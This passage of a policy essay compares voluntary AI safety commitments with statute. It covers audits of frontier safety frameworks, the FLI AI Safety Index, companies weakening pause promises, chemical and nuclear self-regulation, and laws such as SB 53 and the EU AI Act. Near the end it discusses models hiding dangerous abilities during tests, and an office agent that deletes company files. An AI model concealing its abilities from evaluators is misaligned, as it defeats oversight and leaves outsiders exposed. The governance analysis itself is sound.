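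The same caution applies to a recent count in China. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that SemiAnalysis, an American research company, looked for safety results for 857 models that nine Chinese developers had released since 2021. The company found results for 31 models, or 3.6 per cent, and only nine of those models had results available by launch. Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, had promised in December 2024 to assess models for safety before release. But companies can keep that promise without publishing the results, and many of the 857 models came out before it was made. Counting developers instead of models also gives a higher share. In a survey by Concordia AI, three of 13 Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations.

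Outsiders may now have less information for checking whether companies keep their commitments. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may be due to new questions and newly included companies. IBM came first with 95 points but had received only 53.3 per cent from Wang and colleagues, so a company can be open about its models without documenting that it kept its promises.

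### The Seoul commitments

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined just before the deadline, according to MLex (2025), bringing the total to 20.

This promise was much easier to audit than most because it had a deadline and anyone could see whether a company had published a document. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records that 12 of the 20 companies had done so by December 2025.

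Even the number of companies without a framework depends on what the auditor accepts as one. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Two more companies had published documents that fell short. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Neither document was a plan for managing severe risks from frontier models, so it seems right to count eight companies as lacking a framework, though a more generous auditor would count six.

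The Future of Life Institute found little change among the companies it checked in June 2026. Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) still had no framework, 16 months after the deadline. Five months later, Mistral signed the Paris Call.

The promise seems to have changed what some companies did. More than half of the twelve frameworks appeared in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the days before the Paris summit. The timing suggests that a public deadline hurried them, though some might have written one eventually anyway. This is encouraging for scientists who want companies to adopt a norm, but the promise committed companies only to publishing a framework. Stelling and colleagues found that vague wording often makes it impossible to tell whether companies follow their frameworks.

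### The AI Safety Index

Twice a year, the Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on a wider range of safety practices. For the summer 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), staff gathered evidence on nine companies and sent each a survey. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six areas, from testing for dangerous abilities to protecting whistleblowers. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew about, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

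No company did better than a C+:

| Company | Overall grade | Seoul framework in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Published |
| OpenAI | C | Published |
| Google DeepMind | C | Published |
| Meta | D+ | Published |
| Z.ai | D- | Promised but not published |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | Never promised |
| xAI | F | Published |
| DeepSeek | F | Never promised |
| Mistral | F | Promised but not published |

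The grades only partly measure whether companies kept their promises, because the experts judged them against the experts' own standards of good practice. DeepSeek failed even though it had never made a promise about frameworks. xAI made that promise and kept it but also failed, in part because its framework does not tie dangerous test results to decisions about release.

The institute campaigns on the subject it grades. It organised the 2023 pause letter and a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it can be done safely. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed the 2025 statement, and another is whether it answered the institute's survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the experts, including Stuart Russell, are prominent critics of the industry.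 A different panel might well have given higher grades, so the ranking and the quoted evidence deserve more trust than the letter grades.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the survey. It let them supply information that was not public, but the institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it. Mistral, which did not answer, told Axios that the grading penalises developers who publish their models' weights. It argued that its customers can add whatever safety controls they need, and that open models are a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe for everybody.

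Outsiders can examine an open model more thoroughly, as Mistral argues, but a company that publishes its weights can also publish a plan for severe risks. Meta has done both, and Mistral promised such a plan in Seoul.

### Weakened promises to pause

The 2026 Index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic once promised to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, even if its competitors did not. It now promises only to consider a pause, depending partly on what they do. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards in response to risks from other developers' models if it says so publicly, does not increase the overall risk of severe harm and remains more protective than those developers. The reviewers concluded that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in its earlier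 frameworks, and that Meta had also retreated.

Anthropic justified the change by arguing that pausing is a collective action problem, like the prisoner's dilemma. This reasoning is sound within limits, but it implies that the original promise was never very credible, because Anthropic already had rivals when it made it. METR's policy director saw the change as further evidence that society is unprepared for catastrophic risks from AI. He worried that without clear thresholds, danger could rise so gradually that nobody ever decides to stop.

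A simple audit would miss these changes. In December 2025, METR counted eight frameworks with conditions for halting development, and half of them belong to the four companies that have weakened their promises. All four companies still have a framework, so each gets full credit for publishing one. The institute's own record lists Anthropic's framework as substantially implemented, based on the company's survey answer. Anthropic may well be implementing it, but the framework now requires less than it used to.

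The Seoul signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. An auditor should therefore compare each new version of a framework with that promise as well as with the previous version. A company that openly changes its policy before reaching a threshold has not lied. But if it can change the policy whenever it nears a threshold, other companies cannot rely on that policy when deciding whether to hold back themselves.

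### Responsible Care

Older industries provide better evidence about what happens when companies promise to regulate themselves. The best-studied programme is Responsible Care, which the main American association of chemical manufacturers adopted in the late 1980s. The industry feared stricter laws after a 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Every member of the association had to accept principles and codes of practice on matters such as pollution, accidents and transport. But members assessed their own progress, the association did not require outside inspections, and through the 1990s it expelled no one for failing to comply.

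Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register in which American plants must report how much of each listed chemical they release. They weighted the chemicals by toxicity and estimated what a plant of a given size and industry would normally release. They could then see whether each plant was cleaner or dirtier than expected, and how this changed between 1987 and 1996.

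Suppose a member's plant cuts its annual releases from 15 units to 12 over some years, while a non-member's plant goes from 15 to 10. The member could truthfully advertise a 20 per cent reduction, but the non-member has improved more. King and Lenox found roughly this pattern, with members improving more slowly than non-members after the programme began.

They concluded that it is hard for an industry to regulate itself without explicit sanctions. Companies that did little could share the good reputation of those that did a lot. Members may also have differed from non-members in ways the data did not capture, since the companies that joined tended to be those with a reputation for polluting.

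Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in two studies published in 2013. They also found that the programme had not reduced pollution, and estimated that members' plants released about 16 per cent more toxic air pollution than similar plants outside it. However, they estimated that membership cut the likelihood of an accident by about two-thirds.

Both results came from the same programme, which had no inspectors or penalties. A likely explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's plant and kills its workers, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If so, voluntary norms work better when breaking them hurts the company itself. AI companies should then be fairly good at guarding their model weights, which are very valuable to them. This is another reason to suspect that many of the zeros for weight security reflect secrecy. The companies have less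 reason to keep a promise that mainly protects outsiders, such as a promise to delay a profitable model.

Researchers could evaluate Responsible Care only because the law made members and non-members publish the same figures. Nobody has comparable data on AI companies.

### The nuclear operators' inspections

American nuclear operators built a much stricter system. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) by the end of that year to inspect one another. The title of Joseph Rees's book on how INPO worked, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), refers to the operators' belief that another serious accident at any plant could end the whole industry.

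Roughly every two years, an INPO team that includes engineers on loan from other companies spends about two weeks at each plant. The inspectors watch people work, question them and grade the plant. INPO keeps the grades from the public but reveals them at a private meeting of the operators' chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant has to face the others. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums.

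INPO's most famous intervention concerned the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had been criticising the plant privately for years when, in March 1987, the government's regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, ordered it to close after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board of directors that the company's management was to blame, and the two top executives left in 1988. The episode counts both for and against peer inspection, since INPO's criticism had little effect until the regulator stepped in.

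The industry's safety record improved a great deal. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to fewer than two in the early 1990s. But the Commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so the improvement was not all due to INPO. INPO's inspectors also miss some problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost all the way through part of the reactor's steel lid.

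### Inspection, sanctions and shared liability

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Nuclear operators | AI companies in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Each member checks itself | Inspectors, including staff of other operators | Outsiders who read published documents, and invited auditors at some companies |
| Who learns the result | Mainly the association | Other chief executives, the insurer and the regulator | Anyone, for the public audits |
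| Penalty for failing | Expulsion in theory | Shame among peers, higher premiums and a regulator that can close the plant | Mainly bad publicity |
| Who pays for one company's disaster | Mainly that company | Every operator | Mainly that company |

The last row may explain why nuclear operators accepted the other three. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, every operator must contribute, currently up to about $158 million for each reactor it runs. A company with 20 reactors could therefore owe about $3.2 billion for an accident at another company's plant, which gives it a strong interest in how other operators behave. In 1979 the maximum was $5 million per reactor, so at first the operators were probably more worried about losing public support for nuclear power.

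We can't tell how much each feature contributed from only two cases that differ in so many ways. But the pattern fits the game theory of restraint, in which detection and penalties deter cheating. Shared liability gives rivals a reason to insist on both. AI companies face a little inspection, but hardly any sanctions or shared liability.

Wang and colleagues could publish everything they found but never saw inside a company, while INPO's inspectors see almost everything and publish very little. AI needs both inspectors with inside access and more published results. An inspector could check how a company protects its model weights and publish only whether the protection meets a known standard, which would remove the company's best excuse for disclosing nothing. The six companies in the 2026 White House accord have agreed to hire outside auditors, who could start with this check.

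Copying the nuclear operators' peer inspections would be harder. When they founded INPO, most American electricity companies had a monopoly in their own area, so they lost nothing by showing their methods to an engineer from another state. AI companies compete for the same customers and staff, and an OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inspecting Anthropic would learn a great deal. Inspectors would probably have to come from universities, non-profits or government institutes, and agree not to join a rival of the inspected company for some time afterwards. Scientists could supply these inspectors and write the standard they use, but could not make the companies share the cost of one another's disasters. Congress had to pass a law to make nuclear operators do that.

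## Choosing between voluntary norms and statute

A statute binds people who never agreed to it, which is why Congress could make nuclear operators share the cost of one another's accidents. Scientists can write a voluntary norm in days, and their colleagues in rival countries can follow it, but nobody has to. Governments have now tried both statutes and voluntary norms for AI.

### Laws and accords in December 2026

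| Instrument | Legal force | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding | Duties on general-purpose models apply; duties on high-risk systems start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| California's SB 53 | Binding | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Council of Europe convention | Binding on states that ratify it | Open for signature since September 2024 |
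| US Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary for companies | In effect since June 2026 |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Six companies have until 31 December to hire auditors |
| Proposals in Congress | Binding if passed | Three major ones, none of them law |
| Manchester Compact | Undecided | A British proposal for 2027 |

Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that most regulators responded to AI with ethics guidelines and recommendations, whereas the EU chose binding rules. Its AI Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks.

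California's SB 53 is the first American state statute specifically on frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Its main duties require developers that train models with more than $10^{26}$ operations and earn over $500 million a year to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents. The state's attorney general enforces the law, as Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025) explains.

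New York's RAISE Act originally differed more from California's law. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she complained in a memorandum that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026), and legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's. One important difference remains, which is that a new office in New York's financial regulator can write further rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

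The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law is a treaty, but each country that joins may decide how to deal with private companies. Eleven states from outside the Council helped to negotiate it. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that none of these states was from Africa, South Asia, Southeast Asia or continental East Asia.

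The US government relies on voluntary arrangements. Under the executive order of June 2026, the director of the NSA uses a classified test to decide which models have cyber abilities advanced enough to count as "covered". Developers of those models may then give the government early access. The order creates no right enforceable in court, according to its text in the Federal Register (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Tanner and colleagues observe that the order does not specify what officials should look for during the access period.

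The White House accord of September calls for four layers of control at each company: safeguards on its models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies are to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The board committees should also have met to review compliance by the January deadline. The accord sets no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so six companies could each pass a different audit.

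Members of Congress have proposed stronger measures. The news site Transformer reports in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that the three main proposals would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's proposal would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on 30 November and plans to seek agreement on it during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. G20 agreements do not legally bind members, so the compact would probably begin as soft law.

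### Speed and revision

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, and the duties on high-risk systems were originally to start on 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, amended the Act. It moved the start to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts. The first of these duties will apply just over 79 months after the proposal, and the last just over 87 months.

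Singapore published the first edition of its Consensus on 8 May 2025, 12 days after the scientists met, and the second about 14 months later, in July 2026. At that pace, scientists could revise a text five times in the 79 months that Europeans will have waited for the first high-risk duties.

This comparison makes the Singapore text look better than it should, because listing research priorities is easier than deciding what an employer must do before it uses hiring software. The Singapore AI Safety Institute describes the text as "not a policy document". It does not assign the research to anyone, and it sets no deadline or penalty. A company can ignore it without breaking a promise, and someone harmed by an unsafe model cannot use it to demand anything.

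Legislatures can also move quickly. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and it took effect less than 12 months later. But he had a head start, because the legislature had passed a broader bill of his in 2024, which the governor vetoed. The governor then asked a group of academics for advice, and the findings in *California SB 53* (2025) cite their report.

Even the EU revised its statute faster than the scientists revised their norms. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025, and it came into force just over eight months later, on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Much of the amendment only postponed duties, which is easier to agree on than adding new ones, but legislators also banned AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent.

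Voluntary norms are easy to revise, which can be a disadvantage. Four leading companies have weakened or dropped their promises to pause without needing anyone's permission. A legislature that wants to weaken a law has to propose the change in public and win a vote.

### Reach and technical quality

People under different legislatures can work on a voluntary text together. Staff of OpenAI and Huawei both contributed to the second Singapore Consensus, although neither the US Congress nor the Chinese government could have required both to take part.

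A statute can also reach abroad if foreign companies want to sell in the country that passed it. Schwab and colleagues describe a dispute over whether this will work for AI. One side argues that the EU's rules will not change what people elsewhere get, because a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give the full safety documents only to Europeans. The other side replies that many of the EU's safety measures apply to the model itself, and that making a separate version for each market would cost too much. Both may be right about different rules. A duty to document a test can affect only what a company does for the EU market, while a safeguard trained into its only model will be present wherever that model is sold.

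So far, few laws apply to the companies that develop frontier AI. Schwab and colleagues examined AI rules in 20 jurisdictions that have no frontier developer, counting the EU as one jurisdiction. Sixteen addressed at least three of four areas: assessing severe risks, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses or abilities, and reporting incidents. But only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. California can do more than most countries to regulate frontier developers because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters there.

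Scientists usually understand the tests better than legislators do, so their norms should be technically better. The EU's experience supports this. It postponed its high-risk duties mainly because the technical standards explaining how to comply were late, as were the national authorities. A law that fixed today's tests in place would also preserve their weaknesses, and Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers consider evaluation an immature science, or even an "art".

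Governments, however, have classified information relevant to some tests. The NSA knows more than most academics about how states attack computer networks, so its classified benchmark may be better than any public one, but outsiders cannot check. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) treats the benchmark and the review period as significant government machinery, even though companies take part voluntarily.

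Scientists can also write the technical part of a statutory scheme. Independent experts drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the working groups. The technical quality of rules probably depends more on who drafts them than on whether they are binding.

### Compliance, authority and remedy

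Audits have found documentation for only about half of what companies promised the White House in 2023. A statute adds penalties, but it does not guarantee compliance either. New York City forbids employers to use automated hiring tools without an independent bias audit and requires them to publish a summary of the results. In 2024 Lucas Wright and colleagues reported finding audit reports from only 18 of 391 employers. Employers could decide whether the law covered their software, so a missing report did not prove a breach. A frontier AI law with an equally loose definition would make breaches just as hard to establish.

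The size of the penalty also matters. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the European maximum is $600 million, which is 600 times the Californian maximum for a single violation. If such a company could earn $50 million by releasing a model a week before its safeguards were ready, a single Californian fine would not deter it, even if it knew it would have to pay.

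Statute's clearest advantage is democratic authority. Legislators hold hearings, vote in public and can lose their seats, whereas nobody elected the scientists at a private dialogue. But government schemes can be less open than scientific ones such as the Singapore Consensus, which anyone can read and criticise. In August 2026 officials met the largest AI companies at the White House to clear up confusion over the rules for frontier models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that the government did not publish the rulebook.

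People harmed by an AI system get no compensation under voluntary norms and little under most AI statutes. Fines under SB 53 go to the state, and members of the public cannot sue under it. The EU's AI Act lets people complain to a regulator but does not provide for damages, and in 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability. Victims mostly have to rely on general law. In Europe they will soon have a better chance, because a revised directive makes producers liable for defective software as well as physical goods, for products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. In the United States, victims can sue for negligence, but they have to prove that the developer was careless.

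### Why states prefer soft law

Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal gave the standard explanation in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000). They call an agreement hard law if its obligations are binding, its wording is precise and it gives an outside body the power to interpret or enforce it. Weakening any of the three makes the agreement softer. The Council of Europe's AI convention, for example, is binding but leaves a lot to each state's discretion.

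One argument is that states prefer softer agreements for three main reasons. They may not know how a problem will develop and may fear committing to the wrong rule (uncertainty). They may not want outsiders to judge or limit their decisions, especially on security (sovereignty costs). They may also find that negotiating a precise, binding text takes too much time and effort (bargaining costs).

Uncertainty explains a good deal about how AI is governed. Abbott and Snidal expected that states unsure of the future might accept either a binding agreement with vague terms or a precise one that was not binding. Legislators in the EU and California did something similar when they passed laws despite the uncertainty. The EU made its duties binding and left the technical detail to standards bodies, and California left much of the detail to the companies.

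Sovereignty costs help to explain why the United States voted against even a UN scientific panel with no power over it, but not why it chose voluntary arrangements at home, where no foreign body would have had a say. In the executive order, the administration gives a different reason, that it refuses to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The theory is about agreements between states, so it is less useful for explaining the choices of a government that wants its own companies to beat foreign competitors.

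The record best fits the explanation that rules are harder to agree on when more parties must bargain. California needed one legislature and under nine months to pass SB 53. The EU needed agreement among 27 governments and the European Parliament to pass its AI Act, which took about three years. The UN's 193 members have not agreed on any enforceable red line. The three texts also differ in ambition, which accounts for some of the difference in results.

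Abbott and Snidal also argued that hard law is most useful when a party could gain a lot by cheating and the others would struggle to notice. Both conditions hold for frontier AI. AI therefore has the features that lead states to choose soft law as well as those that make soft law likely to fail.

### How a norm hardens

A voluntary norm can harden, acquiring real penalties, through several routes, most of which do not require a new statute.

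Funders can make the norm a condition of their grants, as the NIH did for recombinant DNA research, but this gives them little influence over frontier AI companies.

Customers can write the norm into contracts. Governments buy a lot of AI, and Faveri and colleagues list procurement requirements among the ways a government can use its spending to change companies' behaviour. But a buyer can also use its spending to discourage restraint. Tanner and colleagues report that in June 2026 President Trump ordered an end to government contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. A company that had adopted a scientists' norm against certain military uses could lose sales because of it.

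Insurers can refuse to cover a company that ignores a voluntary safety norm, or charge it more. American fire insurers paid for a laboratory to test electrical goods and helped to produce the first National Electrical Code in 1897, which cities and states later wrote into law. They could do this because electrical fires were common enough for them to estimate their losses, but insurers have very little data on severe AI accidents. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard policy forms that exclude generative AI from general liability cover, and an insurer that excludes a risk has no reason to set safety conditions for it.

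Courts can treat a voluntary norm as evidence of what a careful company would have done. In 1932 an American appeals court held a tug owner liable for barges lost in a storm because its two tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few owners supplied radios at the time, but the court reasoned that they were cheap and obviously useful. A court could likewise find a developer negligent for ignoring a precaution that scientists had recommended, even if its competitors had ignored it too. However, courts would only rule on this after someone had been harmed, and a company could defend itself by showing that it had followed a weak norm.

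Finally, legislators can refer to the norm in a statute. Ohio did this in 2018 with cybersecurity standards that had started out as voluntary. It gave companies a defence against some lawsuits over stolen data if their security followed a recognised standard.

### How two laws use the companies' own frameworks

Frontier safety frameworks are now becoming legal requirements. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of SB 53, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, what it does when a model reaches them, and its approach to including international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. Scientists who get a safety norm into an international standard can therefore oblige companies to explain what they do about it, though not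 necessarily to follow it.

A company that breaks its own framework can be fined, although Stelling and colleagues caution that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. If the company makes an important change to its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The law still lets companies choose most of their own obligations, which gives them a reason to word their commitments loosely. A developer that wrote that it "will pause" after a worrying test, but releases the model without pausing, has broken its framework and may have to pay a penalty. If it had written that it "may consider" a pause, the same release would not break its framework. New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to adhere to their frameworks, as Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* explains, but the state's new office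 could use its rulemaking power to require more definite wording.

The EU puts more pressure on what developers' risk-management frameworks contain. A developer can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing the code of practice, and signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria for managing risk. Companies may refuse to sign, as Meta did in 2025, but must then show compliance another way. The 2026 amendment notes that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption that a signatory complies.

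The European model seems better for a norm that scientists have written, because a company cannot get around the norm by promising little. But that model needs a regulator with enough technical staff to judge the frameworks companies submit. California's model needs less expertise and lets the public see what each company has promised.

### Do voluntary schemes delay law?

Critics of voluntary schemes argue that companies offer them to avoid stricter rules. The best evidence comes from environmental policy. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz ran experiments with American voters, environmental activists and government officials. All three groups became less inclined to seek tougher government rules when told about voluntary programmes in which companies modestly reduced pollution. The effect was strongest when every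 company in the industry had joined. The cases were hypothetical, so the experiments do not establish how often real laws have failed for this reason.

Events in Washington fit the charge. An earlier draft of the June 2026 executive order would have required 90 days of testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*, but the final order made early access voluntary. When Trump signed the accord in September, he told reporters that AI companies should police themselves (Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Calls for regulation were growing at the time, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

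The administration has also tried to weaken existing statutes. In December 2025 Trump directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* reports. The voluntary schemes did not necessarily cause the opposition to law, since an administration that dislikes regulation would probably resist it with or without an accord.

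Defenders reply that voluntary schemes help work out what a law should require. Frontier frameworks are their best example. California made them compulsory in September 2025, so Anthropic's original policy became a legal duty for its largest competitors within 24 months. Legislators could copy a practice that several companies had already shown to be feasible, which made it harder for the companies to call the duty impossible. The White House accord itself says that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense.

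However, a law built on a voluntary practice can inherit its faults, including the vague wording that Stelling and colleagues found in the frameworks. Without an existing practice to build on, California's legislators might have required more, or passed nothing.

Most of the 20 jurisdictions surveyed have guidance or strategies on general-purpose AI, and few have binding rules. This is consistent with both views, since they could be preparing to legislate or using the guidance as a substitute. A single survey cannot distinguish the two, but Schwab and her colleagues could repeat it in a few years and count how many of the non-binding provisions had become law.

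The evidence so far suggests that voluntary schemes have contributed to the content of AI law, but their effect on its timing is uncertain. The charge that they delay legislation applies less to scientists than to companies. The IDAIS signatories have asked for compulsory rules in their own statements, so a government would find it difficult to cite those statements as a reason not to legislate. Scientists who write a norm for companies could guard further against the charge by including an expiry date. For example, they could announce that if fewer than nine in ten frontier developers have published test results after a year, they will ask legislators to make publication compulsory. The White House accord sets deadlines for hiring auditors but none for deciding whether to turn its measures into law.

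### Sorting a risk into norm, statute or both

Four questions help to decide how to handle a particular risk:

1. **Who suffers if a company is careless?** If it is mainly the company itself, or customers who can sue it or go elsewhere, a voluntary norm is probably enough. An office agent that deletes its own company's files is this kind of risk.
2. **If outsiders suffer, would a company gain by ignoring the norm?** If it would lose more in reputation than it gained, scientists can rely on a norm and check compliance after a fixed period. If it would gain, there should be a law. Where the harm could be catastrophic or irreversible, legislators should not wait for proof that companies are cheating.
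3. **Can legislators describe the required conduct well enough for an inspector to check it?** If so, they should put it in a statute. If not, they need both: a statute for the duties that an inspector can already check, and a norm for the methods that scientists are still working out.
4. **Do the legislators have power over the people who must comply?** Where they don't, a voluntary norm is the best temporary measure, alongside whatever law they can enforce at home.

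AI "nudification" tools, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude, are a fairly clear case for statute. The tools harm the people in the photographs, who are usually not the customers. The makers profit from the abuse and have little reputation to lose, so a code of conduct would not stop them.

Legislators can also describe the conduct they want to ban. The EU's new ban covers systems intended to make such images, as well as systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly make them and lack reasonable safeguards. It also prohibits people from deliberately using any AI system to make them. The Singapore Consensus describes the science of preventing image-based abuse as comparatively mature, and says the main obstacles are agreeing on common standards and getting companies to adopt them. The EU cannot easily stop someone abroad from posting such a model online, but it can punish people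 within its territory who use it. Scientists still have a small role in tracking the state of the art, because the EU counts safeguards as adequate only if they match it.

The risk that a model will hide dangerous abilities during tests calls for both voluntary norms and statute. If someone later used the model to carry out an attack, people outside the company would suffer. The company might also benefit from not testing thoroughly, since finding a hidden ability could delay a release. But no test reliably reveals whether a model is hiding something, so inspectors could not reliably check compliance with a law that simply prohibited the release of such models.

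A statute could instead require developers to keep complete records of their tests, give independent testers access before release, report incidents by a deadline and protect employees who raise concerns. An inspector could check all of these today. SB 53 already covers incident reporting and employee protection, but it does not require access for independent testers. Scientists would write the tests and revise them about once a year, and a regulator would decide in public whether to adopt each new edition.

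American states and the EU could apply such a law to most of the leading Western developers. They have much less power over Chinese companies that do not sell in their markets, so for those companies the scientists' norm would have no legal backing until China passed a similar law. If one of the tests proved reliable over several editions, legislators could make passing it a condition of release.
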